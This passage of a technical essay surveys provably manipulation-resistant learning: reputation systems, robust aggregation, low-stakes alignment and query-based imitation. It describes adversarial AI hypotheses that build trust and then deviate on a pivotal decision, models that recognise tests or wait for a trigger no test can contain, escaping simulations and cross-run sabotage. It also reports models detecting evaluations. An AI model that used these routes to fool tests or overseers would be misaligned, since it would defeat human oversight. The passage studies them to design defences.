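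Resnick and Sami prove that any $(n, c)$-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of order at least $\log(n/c)$ from each genuine rater. The attackers in their proof simply rate at random. With 1,000 such accounts, about one will have a perfect record after ten items. The system can't distinguish that account from a genuine rater, so it has to limit the influence of both. With a million accounts, about one will still have a perfect record after about twenty items.

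If an attacker can open any number of accounts and have them guess at random, some account will match whatever record the system requires. Resnick and Sami conclude that a system robust against unlimited false identities would have to discard all information from genuine raters.

### What "damage" leaves out

The limit of $c$ covers only the immediate change each rating makes to the forecast. Recommender systems also use ratings to interpret later ratings, for example by identifying users with similar tastes. An attacker who knows the algorithm can enter ratings that distort later forecasts, and the resulting harm does not reduce the attacker's allowance. If the distortion makes a genuine rating move the forecast the wrong way, the limiter reduces the genuine rater's allowance. Resnick and Sami compare this with a trader who misleads a prediction market to profit from the errors that follow.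 They consider the threat more serious in recommender systems, where the effect of a rating is easier to predict, and leave it as an open problem.

Damage is also a sum over items, so the limiter allows the attack on the sixth item. Resnick and Sami contrast their scheme with a voting system that sets a fixed limit on how far each participant can change the outcome. They chose to limit net damage because a fixed limit discards more information from genuine raters.

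If the designer added a fixed limit to the example, so that no rater could move a forecast more than a fifth of the way, the attacker would have moved the sixth forecast only to 0.2. But even the best genuine rater could remove at most a fifth of the error, and ten trusted false accounts, rating one after another, could still push the forecast to 0.89.

A small $c$ does not always remove the motive for an attack, because the limiter measures damage as forecast error, while a seller's profit from one false recommendation depends on the product. If a single item is valuable enough, an attacker may be willing to spend months giving helpful ratings before giving a false one.

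### DSybil

Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil*, describe a defence for sites where every item, such as a news story or a shared file that may be corrupt, is either good or bad. Accounts vote for items they claim are good. A user, Alice, tries one recommended item at a time and reports whether it was good. DSybil keeps a trust score for each account for Alice, starting at zero.

An item is "overwhelming" if the combined trust of its voters reaches a fixed threshold. DSybil recommends an overwhelming item if there is one, and otherwise picks an item at random. What happens next depends on Alice's report:

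- If the item was bad, its voters lose half of their trust.
- If it was good and not overwhelming, voters with no trust share a fixed starting amount, and then every voter's trust doubles.
- If it was good and overwhelming, nobody's trust changes.

The last rule prevents attackers from gaining trust by voting for items that DSybil would have recommended anyway. A Bayesian mixture likewise gives no extra weight to an expert whose forecast matches the mixture's. But attackers can also use the rule to stop honest users from gaining trust, by voting for the same items as those users and making the items overwhelming.

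Even under the worst attack, the expected number of bad recommendations over Alice's time on the site is of order $D \log M$, where $M$ is the largest number of false accounts that vote on any one item. The other factor, $D$, is the smallest number of users with Alice's tastes whose votes together cover a large share of the good items, say 60%. If half of all items are good and $D$ is 5, Yu and colleagues' formula limits the expected number to about 630 when items have up to 100,000 voters, and to about 1,200 when they have up to 10 billion. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the order $D \log M$.

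Small changes to the rules can break this guarantee. If votes for every good item earned trust, all $M$ false accounts could vote for good items until each had enough trust to make an item overwhelming with its vote alone. Each could then cause one bad recommendation, so the loss would grow in proportion to $M$.

The guarantee is useful only if $D$ is small. In a year of data from Digg, fewer than five users were enough to cover 60% of the stories, even when Yu and colleagues assumed that only one user in a hundred shared Alice's tastes. So few were enough because a few people vote far more than everyone else. With 10 billion false votes on each story and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad, or about 4% if Alice had used the system for a month before the attack began.

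DSybil tolerates an unlimited number of false identities over time, but it needs a limit on how many vote on the same item, and its loss keeps growing as $M$ grows. It therefore doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's impossibility result. Yu and colleagues suggest enforcing a loose limit during heavy attacks by making each account solve a one-minute computational puzzle every week. An attacker would then need about a million hijacked computers to cast 10 billion votes on one item.

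### When advisers rarely meet the same user twice

The Influence Limiter and DSybil both need the same raters to advise the same user repeatedly. In a large online marketplace, a buyer may never see the same reviewer twice. Christiano designs a system for this situation in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014). In each round, two users, or a user and a resource such as a shop, can interact, with payoffs between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. The system aims to let honest users do nearly as well as if they had known each other from the start and dealt only with one another.

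With $N$ users and $T$ rounds, the honest users' expected total payoff falls short of that goal by at most order $\rho\,(NT^2)^{1/3}$. If $k = T/N$ is the number of rounds per user, each dishonest user reduces the honest users' total payoff by an amount of order $\rho k^{2/3}$. Ignoring constant factors, this loss is $100\rho$ when $k$ is 1,000. Christiano also proves that no system can reduce the loss below order $\rho k^{1/2}$, or about $32\rho$ in the same case.

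The guarantee covers every possible group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share the system. The system stores a probability of interacting for each pair of users, starting at 1, and a learning algorithm adjusts these probabilities a little after every round. If some group could do much better by dealing only with its own members, then it would help to raise the probabilities inside the group and lower those between members and outsiders. The algorithm's adjustments do nearly as well as the best fixed adjustment, so no group could do much better by dealing only with its own members.

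Two years later, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) presented a version that works even when most users are malicious and allows the quality of resources to change over time. *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (Christiano, 2017) adds information about who knows whom. Suppose half of all users are manipulative, but only 1% of honest users' friends are. For prediction with expert advice, using the friendship network then reduces the bound on the extra regret per user by a factor of about seven, again ignoring constants.

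Christiano acknowledges that his limit on damage per false identity is weaker than the limits for systems that can learn from repeated advice. Under the Influence Limiter, an account's net damage never exceeds $c/n$, however long it stays. In Christiano's system, the possible damage per account keeps growing with use, although more slowly than the number of interactions. The bound is also proportional to $\rho$, the largest payoff from a single interaction, so one very large stake weakens it, as it would a regret bound.

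### Rules that ignore the record

All of these systems let participants earn influence, so an attacker can save it up for one occasion. A rule that ignores past performance prevents this. Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, look for the best such rule for a single decision, such as combining the judges' scores in a competition when a few judges may have been bribed.

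In Guo and Kong's main model, $n$ experts each report yes or no. The truthful experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. The other $k$ experts are adversarial. They know the right answer, see the truthful reports and work together. Guo and Kong recommend the truncated mean, which discards the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest reports and averages the rest. If seven of ten experts say yes and two may be adversarial, the rule discards two yeses and two noes. Five of the remaining six reports are yeses, so the forecast is 5/6.

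Guo and Kong compare each rule with an ideal one that sees only the truthful reports and knows how their errors are correlated. Under absolute loss, the truncated mean has the smallest worst-case regret of any rule, as long as the adversaries' share is not too large. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and a truthful expert is wrong 20% of the time either way, the results are:

| Share of adversarial experts | Largest expected error of the truncated mean |
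|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.225 |
| 20% | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.35 |
| 37.5% | 0.50 |

When adversaries make up 37.5% of the experts, the rule is no better than a coin toss, and for larger shares the best rule ignores the experts. Below that level, the limit applies to each decision separately, including a pivotal one, and an adversary gains no extra influence from a perfect record. Only the adversaries' share matters, not the total number of experts.

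Guo and Kong also tested several rules on 100 image classifiers, with added adversaries that always contradicted the majority. Simple averaging became much worse as the number of adversaries grew. A majority vote did almost as well as the theoretically best rule, because most of the classifiers were right most of the time.

The truncated mean ignores the experts' past accuracy, so if 30% of them lie every day, its error can stay at 0.35 forever. A Hedge forecaster with a suitable learning rate would gradually bring its average error down to about 0.20, the rate of a truthful expert. But adversaries who know the answers could predict correctly until they held nearly all of Hedge's weight, then make its forecast almost completely wrong on a day of their choice. The truncated mean's expected error on that day would still be at most 0.35.

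The rule also depends on knowing roughly how many adversaries there are. Guo and Kong find that regret grows about in proportion to the error in that estimate. False identities are a particular problem, because an attacker facing 100 honest experts needs only 60 fake accounts to make up 37.5% of the experts. The Influence Limiter has no such threshold, since new accounts start with almost no influence.

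Finally, the truncated mean relies on many experts being about equally well informed. Guo and Kong also consider experts who report probabilities, where one of them may know the answer and the other truthful ones know nothing. A single adversary can then report the opposite of the informed expert with equal certainty. The forecaster sees one confident yes, one confident no and uninformative reports from everyone else, whichever answer is true, so it can do no better than 50%. It needs other evidence, such as past records, to choose between the two confident experts.

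## When no single decision matters much

A designer can use the system only for decisions with small stakes instead of limiting each expert's influence. An adversary then gains little by saving its influence for any one decision, and a bound on total loss may be enough protection. Christiano developed this idea for AI systems whose developers keep retraining them.

### The low-stakes setting

An AI system receives inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and responds with outputs $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Christiano compares it with an aligned system, one that acts as its overseers intend. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system gives output $y$ at step $t$ and is aligned at every later step. This utility includes consequences that appear only years later.

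Two numbers describe the stakes:

- $\rho$ is an upper limit on $U_t(y) - U_t(y')$, the difference that one output can make.
- $k$ is the retraining delay. The developers have time to train on all data up to step $t$ before the system makes its decision at step $t+k$.

The goal is to achieve total utility within order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ of what an aligned system would achieve. The most damage the system can do before retraining is $\rho k$, and Christiano considers the bound meaningful only when $\rho k$ is small compared with the total value at stake.

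The delay helps an adversary. In the river example, the adversary lost all its weight after one lie. With a delay of 100 decisions, it could lie 100 times before the first lie counted against it.

### Splitting the total into single steps

Let $y^*_t$ be the output an aligned system would give in the situation that the real system's earlier outputs have produced. A system that was aligned from the start would achieve $U_1(y^*_1)$, and the real system achieves $U_T(y_T)$. The argument depends on one equality:

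$$U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t).$$

Both sides describe the same history, in which the real system decides up to step $t$ and an aligned one decides everything afterwards. (If chance affects the outcome, the equality holds on average.) The intermediate terms therefore cancel when the differences are added up:

$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\,U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\,\right].$$

Suppose three aligned decisions would achieve a value of 100. The system's first decision lowers the most that an aligned successor could achieve to 98, its second lowers that to 93, and its third is as good as the aligned one. The three decisions lose 2, 5 and 0, for a total loss of 7.

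Ordinary regret has trouble with forecasts that change what happens next, such as one that persuades a town not to raise its flood wall. Christiano's definition avoids this problem because $U_t$ counts later floods as effects of the decision about the wall, but this requires the overseers to score each decision by all its future effects.

*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) credits the general form of this identity, the performance difference lemma, to Kakade and Langford. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, use the same kind of score to train a learner from a demonstrator. They interrupt the learner at a random moment, try an action, let the demonstrator finish the task and record the cost.

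Ross and Bagnell also show how such a score can mislead. A skilled driver can take a short, narrow road between cliffs, so that road scores higher. A learner that can't drive it safely may fall off, even though it could have managed a longer, safer road. Christiano's comparison would have the same problem if the aligned system were much more capable than the real one.

The identity holds however the system learns, but bounding the sum requires losses that are convex in the system's settings. Online gradient descent adjusts the settings slightly after each loss, in the direction that would have reduced it. For convex losses, its regret with respect to any fixed choice of settings is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$. *Online Strongly Convex Optimization with Unknown Delays* (Wan, Tu and Zhang, 2021) reports that this is the best possible order. Hedge satisfies the convexity condition when it picks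 experts at random, because its expected loss is a weighted average of the experts' losses. Neural networks don't satisfy it, so the bound is unproved for them.

### What the bound allows

Suppose an online shop uses an AI system to choose which product to show each visitor. A good choice earns \$1 and a bad one earns nothing, so $\rho$ is \$1. The shop makes 100,000 choices a day, or 100 million in 1,000 days. The table compares the shop with a power station worth \$1 billion that a single decision could destroy. The table omits constant factors, and its last column gives a tighter bound for delayed feedback.

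| | $\rho$ | $k$ | $T$ | Value at stake | $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ | $\rho\sqrt{kT}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, delay of 100 choices | \$1 | 100 | 100 million | \$100 million | \$1 million | \$0.1 million |
| Shop, delay of one day | \$1 | 100,000 | 100 million | \$100 million | \$1 billion | \$3.2 million |
| Power station | \$1 billion | 1 | 10,000 | \$1 billion | \$100 billion | \$100 billion |

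With a delay of 100 choices, the shop loses at most about 1% of the possible earnings. For the power station, the bound is a hundred times the value of the station, so it doesn't rule out any loss. Faster retraining can't help there, because $k$ is already 1.

For the shop with a one-day delay, $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ is ten times the trivial limit of $\rho T$, the most the shop could lose, even though a whole day of bad choices accounts for only 0.1% of that maximum. It falls below the trivial limit only when $T$ exceeds $k^2$, which would take this shop about 270 years.

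Wan and colleagues describe an old method for delayed feedback that runs $k$ separate copies of the learner and gives each copy every $k$th decision. By the time a copy's turn comes again, the feedback on its last decision has arrived. Each copy makes $T/k$ decisions and has regret of order $\sqrt{T/k}$, so the total regret is of order $k\sqrt{T/k} = \sqrt{kT}$. A single learner that uses the late feedback achieves the same order. *Decentralized Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Feedback Delays* (2026) proves that, for a network of learners with a constant delay, no algorithm can avoid a regret term of this order.

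These bounds assume that every decision eventually gets feedback. In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, Christiano considers a system that answers 100,000 questions a day when people have time to check only one. One bad answer is enough to make a day bad. The system's total log loss is at most 10 bits above that of a good enough predictor. If people checked every answer, each bad day would add at least one bit to the system's loss. But if one answer a day is bad, a single random check finds it once in 100,000 days on average, so the system can have a million bad days before it uses up the 10 bits. Christiano doubts that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days in the worst case.

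*Active learning for opaque predictors* gives the example of an adversarial hypothesis that holds half of the weight and deviates in only a few strategically chosen situations. Checking any one of those situations eliminates the hypothesis, but the overseers have to find one first.

### Why make the assumption, and where it fails

Christiano uses the low-stakes setting to isolate one part of the alignment problem, which is finding a good objective to train on. Developers don't need to anticipate every unusual situation, because if the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the harm becomes serious. They still need to score the decisions correctly. The low-stakes assumption is also about the environment, so a developer can't satisfy it just by supposing that the system is well-intentioned.

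Christiano does not claim that real AI systems always meet the condition that no single decision matters much. To meet it, they would have to be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to design a deployment in which no single decision matters much. An AI agent does research in a sealed datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Training continues throughout, using scores from a debate between AI systems. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if the agent had chosen the most harmful action available, and argue that sabotage would still take more bad actions than one run allows. For example, if an agent takes 10,000 actions per run and 0.1% are bad, a run has ten bad actions on average. The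 argument fails if copies of the agent can coordinate across runs.

They also allow for an imperfect objective. If the training leaves errors in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of decisions, the bound becomes

$$\text{order } \rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T.$$

For the shop with the short delay and an error rate of 1%, the two terms are equal after 100 million choices, when each term is \$1 million. After that the second term is larger, and the average loss can stay at a cent per choice forever. More data does not reduce this loss, because the bad choices score well on the objective.

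Harm can therefore build up even when every step is small. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. AI systems could still make that world steadily worse through a thousand small steps that nobody understands.

Harm that requires a combination of steps is harder to classify. In *low vs high stakes alignment*, awestover asks about a catastrophe with 100 preconditions, each harmless alone. An aligned system that took over after the 99th could still prevent the catastrophe by leaving the last one unmet, so Christiano's definition assigns the entire loss to the 100th step. That makes $\rho$ as large as the catastrophe, and the situation is therefore high-stakes. But measured regret stays at zero until the last step, so retraining has nothing to correct before then.

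In practice, overseers can't compute $U_t$ exactly, because a decision's value may depend on facts that nobody learns until years later. Waiting for those facts would make $k$ enormous. Christiano instead settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, according to somebody's beliefs, and gives up the guarantee that holds for every sequence of outcomes.

### Guarantees when some mistakes are unacceptable

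In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano describes a predictor that satisfies a regret bound but still fails whenever it matters. Its total loss is no worse than any human's, and it is superhuman at predicting some trivial detail. Each success with the detail earns it a "point", which can offset a completely wrong prediction in an important case.

Suppose a predictor beats a human by one bit on each of 10,000 details and loses by 10 bits on each of 20 important decisions. It finishes 9,800 bits ahead. Christiano's remedy is to also compare the predictor with simple modifications of itself, such as a person who follows it on details and uses ordinary judgement on important decisions. That combination would do 200 bits better than the predictor. If the predictor may finish at most 20 bits behind the combination, it can make only two of the 20 errors. Christiano calls this approach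 unsatisfying, and the two remaining errors could still be disastrous.

A system that learns by acting may also have to try each option to find out how good it is. Plaut and colleagues point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees do essentially this. In *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016), the system makes its dangerous mistakes in simulation instead.

In this model, an agent goes through a series of episodes, each with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, a judge can label any record of observations and actions, even an invented one, as catastrophic. The agent can't consult the judge while acting in the real world, and one real catastrophe counts as complete failure. Christiano measures performance by the probability of failure and by the total reward if none occurs.

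Before each real episode, the developers run the agent in every possible environment. Whenever they find a catastrophic record, they train on it with a reward of −1 and search again. The number of corrections is at most the time the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. A limit of 20 mistakes cannot rule out a mistake on a particular date, but if the learner makes all 20 in simulation, it will make none in the real world.

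The search is impractical because an episode with 100 yes-or-no observations has about $10^{30}$ possible sequences. Christiano suggests replacing it with a form of adversarial training, in which a second AI system looks for situations where the agent fails, but doubts that this can work on its own. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried the approach on a filter meant to block descriptions of injuries, with people using software to help them find the filter's failures.

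The model also assumes that some policy is safe whatever the environment does. A commenter points out that this is impossible if the judge looks only at outcomes, because an environment could produce a catastrophe regardless of the agent's actions. The judge therefore has to assess the agent's decision as well. A powerful system's harmful actions might look innocent, so Christiano wants its judge to be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system in training.

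### Searching where the danger is

Random testing is inefficient for finding rare dangers. *Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, shows how a rough guess about where the danger lies can reduce the number of tests needed.

The learner has to choose one of $K$ experts whose recommendations it will follow after deployment. On input $x$, expert $i$ earns a reward $R(x,i)$ of at most $b$ and runs a risk $C(x,i)$ of catastrophe. Its payoff is

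$$R(x,i) - \frac{C(x,i)}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the risk tolerance. If $\tau$ is one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs a million units of reward. The learner first tests the experts without real consequences, seeing the reward and the risk each time. It then deploys one of them. The aim is to choose, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an expert whose average payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

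If the tests use ordinary inputs, a standard algorithm needs a number of tests of order

$$\frac{K\,(b+1/\tau)^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

In Taylor's method, the learner also draws inputs from its guess about where each expert is dangerous. The guess needs a "grain of truth", meaning that it must give every input at least $1/a$ of the probability that the true distribution of dangerous inputs gives it. The learner then corrects for having sampled dangerous inputs too often, and caps the penalty in any one test at $a(b+\varepsilon)$, which replaces the $1/\tau$ in the formula.

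With ten experts, $b = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $a = 100$, and $\tau = \delta = 10^{-6}$, the number of tests falls from about 14 quadrillion to 170 million, ignoring constant factors.

The cap still rules out dangerous experts. The model assumes that at least one expert is perfectly safe, so the best average payoff is at least zero. An expert whose true average penalty is $b+\varepsilon$ or more still has an average capped penalty of at least $b+\varepsilon$, so it falls at least $\varepsilon$ behind the safe one. The chosen expert's average risk is therefore below $\tau(b+\varepsilon)$, or 1.1 in a million per decision. Over 10,000 decisions the risk adds up to at most 1.1%, but keeping it that low over a million decisions would require a much smaller $\tau$.

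A later version of the idea removes the separate test phase and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks in each round. The learner decides at random whether a round is a harmless test or a real decision. Its regret and its number of tests both grow like $T^{5/6}$ (ignoring other factors, 100,000 for a million rounds), and neither depends on $\tau$. However, the learner must receive an estimate each round of how likely it should be to test, and that estimate must never be too low. If the chosen option is dangerous enough, the estimate has to make a test certain. The proof therefore assumes a warning before every pivotal decision, which a competent adversary would try to prevent.

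### An adversary that recognises the test

Safe testing requires that the tests be harmless and that the system behave in them as it would in reality. *Online Learning 2* notes that the first condition fails if the system can escape from its simulation. The second fails if an adversary can tell tests from reality, since it can then imitate the honest expert in every test.

Suppose that in Taylor's model an adversary recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in them. Only the remaining 1% can reveal the danger, so the guess gives dangerous real inputs a hundredth of their former probability, and $a$ rises from 100 to 10,000. The number of tests in the example then rises from 170 million to about 1.7 trillion. If the adversary recognises every test, no finite $a$ satisfies the assumption and the guarantee no longer holds.

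An adversary doesn't need to be good at recognising tests. It could behave well by default and misbehave only after seeing a sign that no test can contain. awestover suggests a blockchain of a length that will exist by 2030 but that nobody can produce earlier. One possible countermeasure is to penalise the system whenever someone can describe an input that would make it misbehave, even if they can't construct that input.

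Current AI systems can often detect tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied simple classifiers to the internal activity of six models, and in every model the classifiers distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. Detection can distort test results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences.

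Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured a gap of the second kind. They tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar cases from real programming work. The models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but in only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test results were a poor guide to real use, even though the models were not hiding bad behaviour.

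More realistic tests help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), simulated deployments brought GPT-5.2's rates of test awareness much closer to those in real use than traditional tests did. But OpenAI has found that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Transformer reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra recognised Apollo Research's tests so often that Apollo concluded the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

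A system can also avoid some dangers without testing them by declining to act in unfamiliar situations. In Liaw and Plaut's model, this caution makes average regret shrink towards zero even when errors are irreparable, provided the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. That condition rules out an adversary that chooses when an unusual input arrives. Caution also gives no protection if the pivotal decision looks like the familiar ones.

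## Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

A system that compares its hypotheses before acting can notice a conflict that their weighted average hides, such as the one on the day the adversary lied about the river. It acts when all the plausible hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a trusted person to decide. An adversary can then block an action, but it can't cause one that the honest hypothesis rules out.

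Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm with proofs. Their system learns to imitate a human demonstrator in an environment that never resets, whereas earlier theory assumed repeated episodes, which let the learner start over after a mistake. Each hypothesis is a model of the demonstrator that assigns a probability to each action the demonstrator might take next, given everything that has happened so far.

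### From disagreement to a query

At every step, the system does four things:

1. It updates the posterior weights by Bayes' rule, using only the steps on which the demonstrator acted. The system's own actions are no evidence about the demonstrator.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the heavier ones. At most $1/\alpha$ hypotheses can pass this test.
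3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one. With the probability that remains, the system makes a query and the demonstrator chooses the action.

Suppose the system imitates an engineer who decides each day whether to open a dam's gate, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

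| | Weight | Open | Keep shut | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 70% | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Hypothesis B | 25% | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Hypothesis C | 5% | 0 | 1 | No |
| System | | 0.6 | 0.1 | Asks with probability 0.3 |

With $\alpha = 0.01$, hypothesis C would count as plausible too. The system would then never open the gate without asking, and it would ask 90% of the time.

A smaller $\alpha$ makes it safer to assume that the honest hypothesis is among the plausible ones, but it also admits more hypotheses that can disagree. Cohen and colleagues suggest a value a few orders of magnitude below the honest hypothesis's prior weight $w$. They prove that the honest hypothesis then stays plausible forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. The inverse of its posterior weight starts at $1/w$ and never rises in expectation, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever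 exceeds $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. Until that happens, the honest hypothesis holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight, which is enough to count as plausible.

In the river example, the honest hypothesis had a prior weight of about one in a million. If $\alpha$ is one in a billion, the chance of ever losing that hypothesis is at most about 0.1%. Now suppose the hypotheses predict what an experienced flood officer would do. On the day of the lie, the adversary assigns probability 1 to the officer staying, and the honest hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the officer evacuating. The lowest probability that either assigns to each action is therefore zero, so the system is sure to ask, whatever the ratio of their weights.

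### What an adversary can still do

An adversary can still bias decisions that the demonstrator makes at random. Suppose a mechanic inspects a machine each day with 50% probability, and the machine breaks if nobody inspects it for ten days in a row. An honest hypothesis assigns 50% probability to each choice. An adversarial hypothesis with the same prior weight assigns 100% probability each day to the mechanic skipping the inspection, and $\alpha$ is 0.0001.

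The lowest probabilities are 0 for inspecting and 0.5 for skipping, so the system asks the mechanic on half the days. The mechanic skips on half of those days, which brings the total chance of a skip to 75%. An inspection can happen only after a query, and it refutes the adversary at once. The adversary has a 5.6% chance of getting through ten days without an inspection, compared with 0.1% if the mechanic acted alone.

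The same arithmetic holds in general. Let $\theta$ be the probability of a query and $q$ the demonstrator's probability of some action. If the honest hypothesis is plausible, the system takes that action without querying with probability at most $q$. Queries add $\theta q$, so the total is at most $(1+\theta)q$. Over a longer history, the factors of $1+\theta$ multiply. In the mechanic's case, $\theta$ is 0.5, and ten factors of 1.5 give the 58-fold increase.

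The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues bounds how much such factors can raise the probability of a bad event. It assumes realizability, meaning here that the true model of the demonstrator has positive prior weight. It also assumes what they call fairness, meaning that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it.

Let $B$ be any event within the first $t$ steps, and let $p$ be its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout. With $|A|$ possible actions, define

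$$s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Under the imitator, the probability that $B$ happens while the honest hypothesis has always stayed plausible is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\ln\ln\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}.$$

This limit shrinks towards zero as $p$ does, but extremely slowly. It falls below 1 only when $p$ is less than about $e^{-t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}$, which is $e^{-17{,}000{,}000}$ with two actions, $w = 1\%$, $\alpha = 0.01\%$ and 1,000 steps. A much better limit for so few steps follows from the fact that no factor $1+\theta$ can exceed 2, so the probability grows at most $2^{1000}$-fold, or about $10^{301}$-fold.

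The guarantee is much stronger for events the demonstrator would never cause. If $p$ is zero, the imitator can't cause the event either as long as the honest hypothesis is plausible, so the total risk is at most $\alpha/w$, or 1% with these numbers.

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked whether the method could keep the risk of catastrophe within a factor $1+\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's. Cohen thought it could but had not proved it, and was 75% confident that the bounds are loose because of the proof technique, not the algorithm.

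Earlier theory of imitation had to assume a limit on how bad an outcome could be, so the theorem compares probabilities instead. Cohen and colleagues argue that people already keep devastating events rare, so a good imitator should keep rare events rare. They would worry far more about an event whose probability rises from one in a billion to 1% than about one whose probability rises from 1% to 2%.

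The inequality doesn't usefully limit events that the demonstrator makes likely, since an event with a probability of 50% needs only a factor of 2 to become certain. If an engineer opens the gate every spring, a successful imitator opens it too, even if that floods a village. The algorithm never observes harm, so it can't distinguish a bad habit from a good one.

### How often the system asks

A system that always asked would satisfy the theorem trivially, so Cohen and colleagues also limit the queries. If $\theta_t$ is the query probability at step $t$, then under realizability

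$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \le s.$$

The proof first bounds the sum of squared disagreements among the plausible hypotheses. The third power appears because the system gets data only when it asks for help. A finite sum of cubes still allows infinitely many queries, but they must become rarer.

The bound implies that the expected number of queries in $t$ steps is at most $t^{2/3}s^{1/3}$. This is better than querying at every step only if $t$ exceeds $s$, which is about $5 \times 10^{15}$ with the numbers above. Because $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, the bound grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved. They suggest starting with a run of queries, which would quickly raise the honest hypothesis's weight if many of the others disagree with it early.

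Their simulation needed far fewer queries than the theorem allows. In it, a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client, the agent says yes to each question with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client leaves once the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities a hundred times better than the client's own.

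In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, $s$ is about $2\times10^{50}$ here. The imitator stayed cautious even after many queries. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading model gave one combination of answers from one client a probability of 22%. Other plausible models gave it between 11% and 44%, so the imitator used the lowest value, 11%.

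### One dissenter at a time

Some dependence on $1/w$ is unavoidable. Christiano shows this with an example of $N$ equally weighted hypotheses about a person, only one of which is honest, and $N$ decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses favor the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different bad hypothesis wrongly predicts that the right action would be catastrophic, and all the other hypotheses are correct.

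On every decision, therefore, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. That hypothesis is usually wrong, but on one decision it is the only one that is right. Nothing in the hypotheses' records or weights distinguishes the two cases, so the system has to ask for help each time until it has refuted all the bad hypotheses.

With 1,000 hypotheses, the Halving Algorithm makes exactly one mistake in this game and can never make more than nine, but that one mistake is the catastrophe. Avoiding it can take up to 999 queries, or about $1/w$, where $w$ is the honest hypothesis's weight. In ordinary prediction, the bound on mistakes grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$, because the learner is allowed to be wrong while it learns. Christiano thinks $w$ could be so small that needing a number of queries proportional to $1/w$ would be unacceptable.

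Cohen agreed that the example is valid but found it far-fetched as a description of the whole learning process, because most wrong hypotheses would already fail to predict a single ordinary paragraph of text. Each early query should therefore remove a large fraction of the weight on wrong hypotheses, and the slow phase would begin only when nearly all the remaining wrong hypotheses were good predictors that erred on purpose. Christiano replied that if the method relies on this, a theorem ought to include it.

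### Acting on a clear lead

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, sketched such a theorem in the same discussion. The setting is simpler. There are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and each hypothesis is certain which one the person would choose. The designer knows two numbers:

- $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the total prior weight of all the adversaries.
- $\delta$ is a lower limit on the prior weight of the honest hypothesis. The system discards every hypothesis with less weight than this at the start.

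Among the hypotheses that no answer has yet refuted, let $p_0$ be the total prior weight of those that predict action 0, and $p_1$ the total for action 1. The system takes action 0 if $p_0 > p_1+\varepsilon$ or if $p_1 = 0$. It takes action 1 if $p_1 > p_0+\varepsilon$ or if $p_0 = 0$. Otherwise it asks for help.

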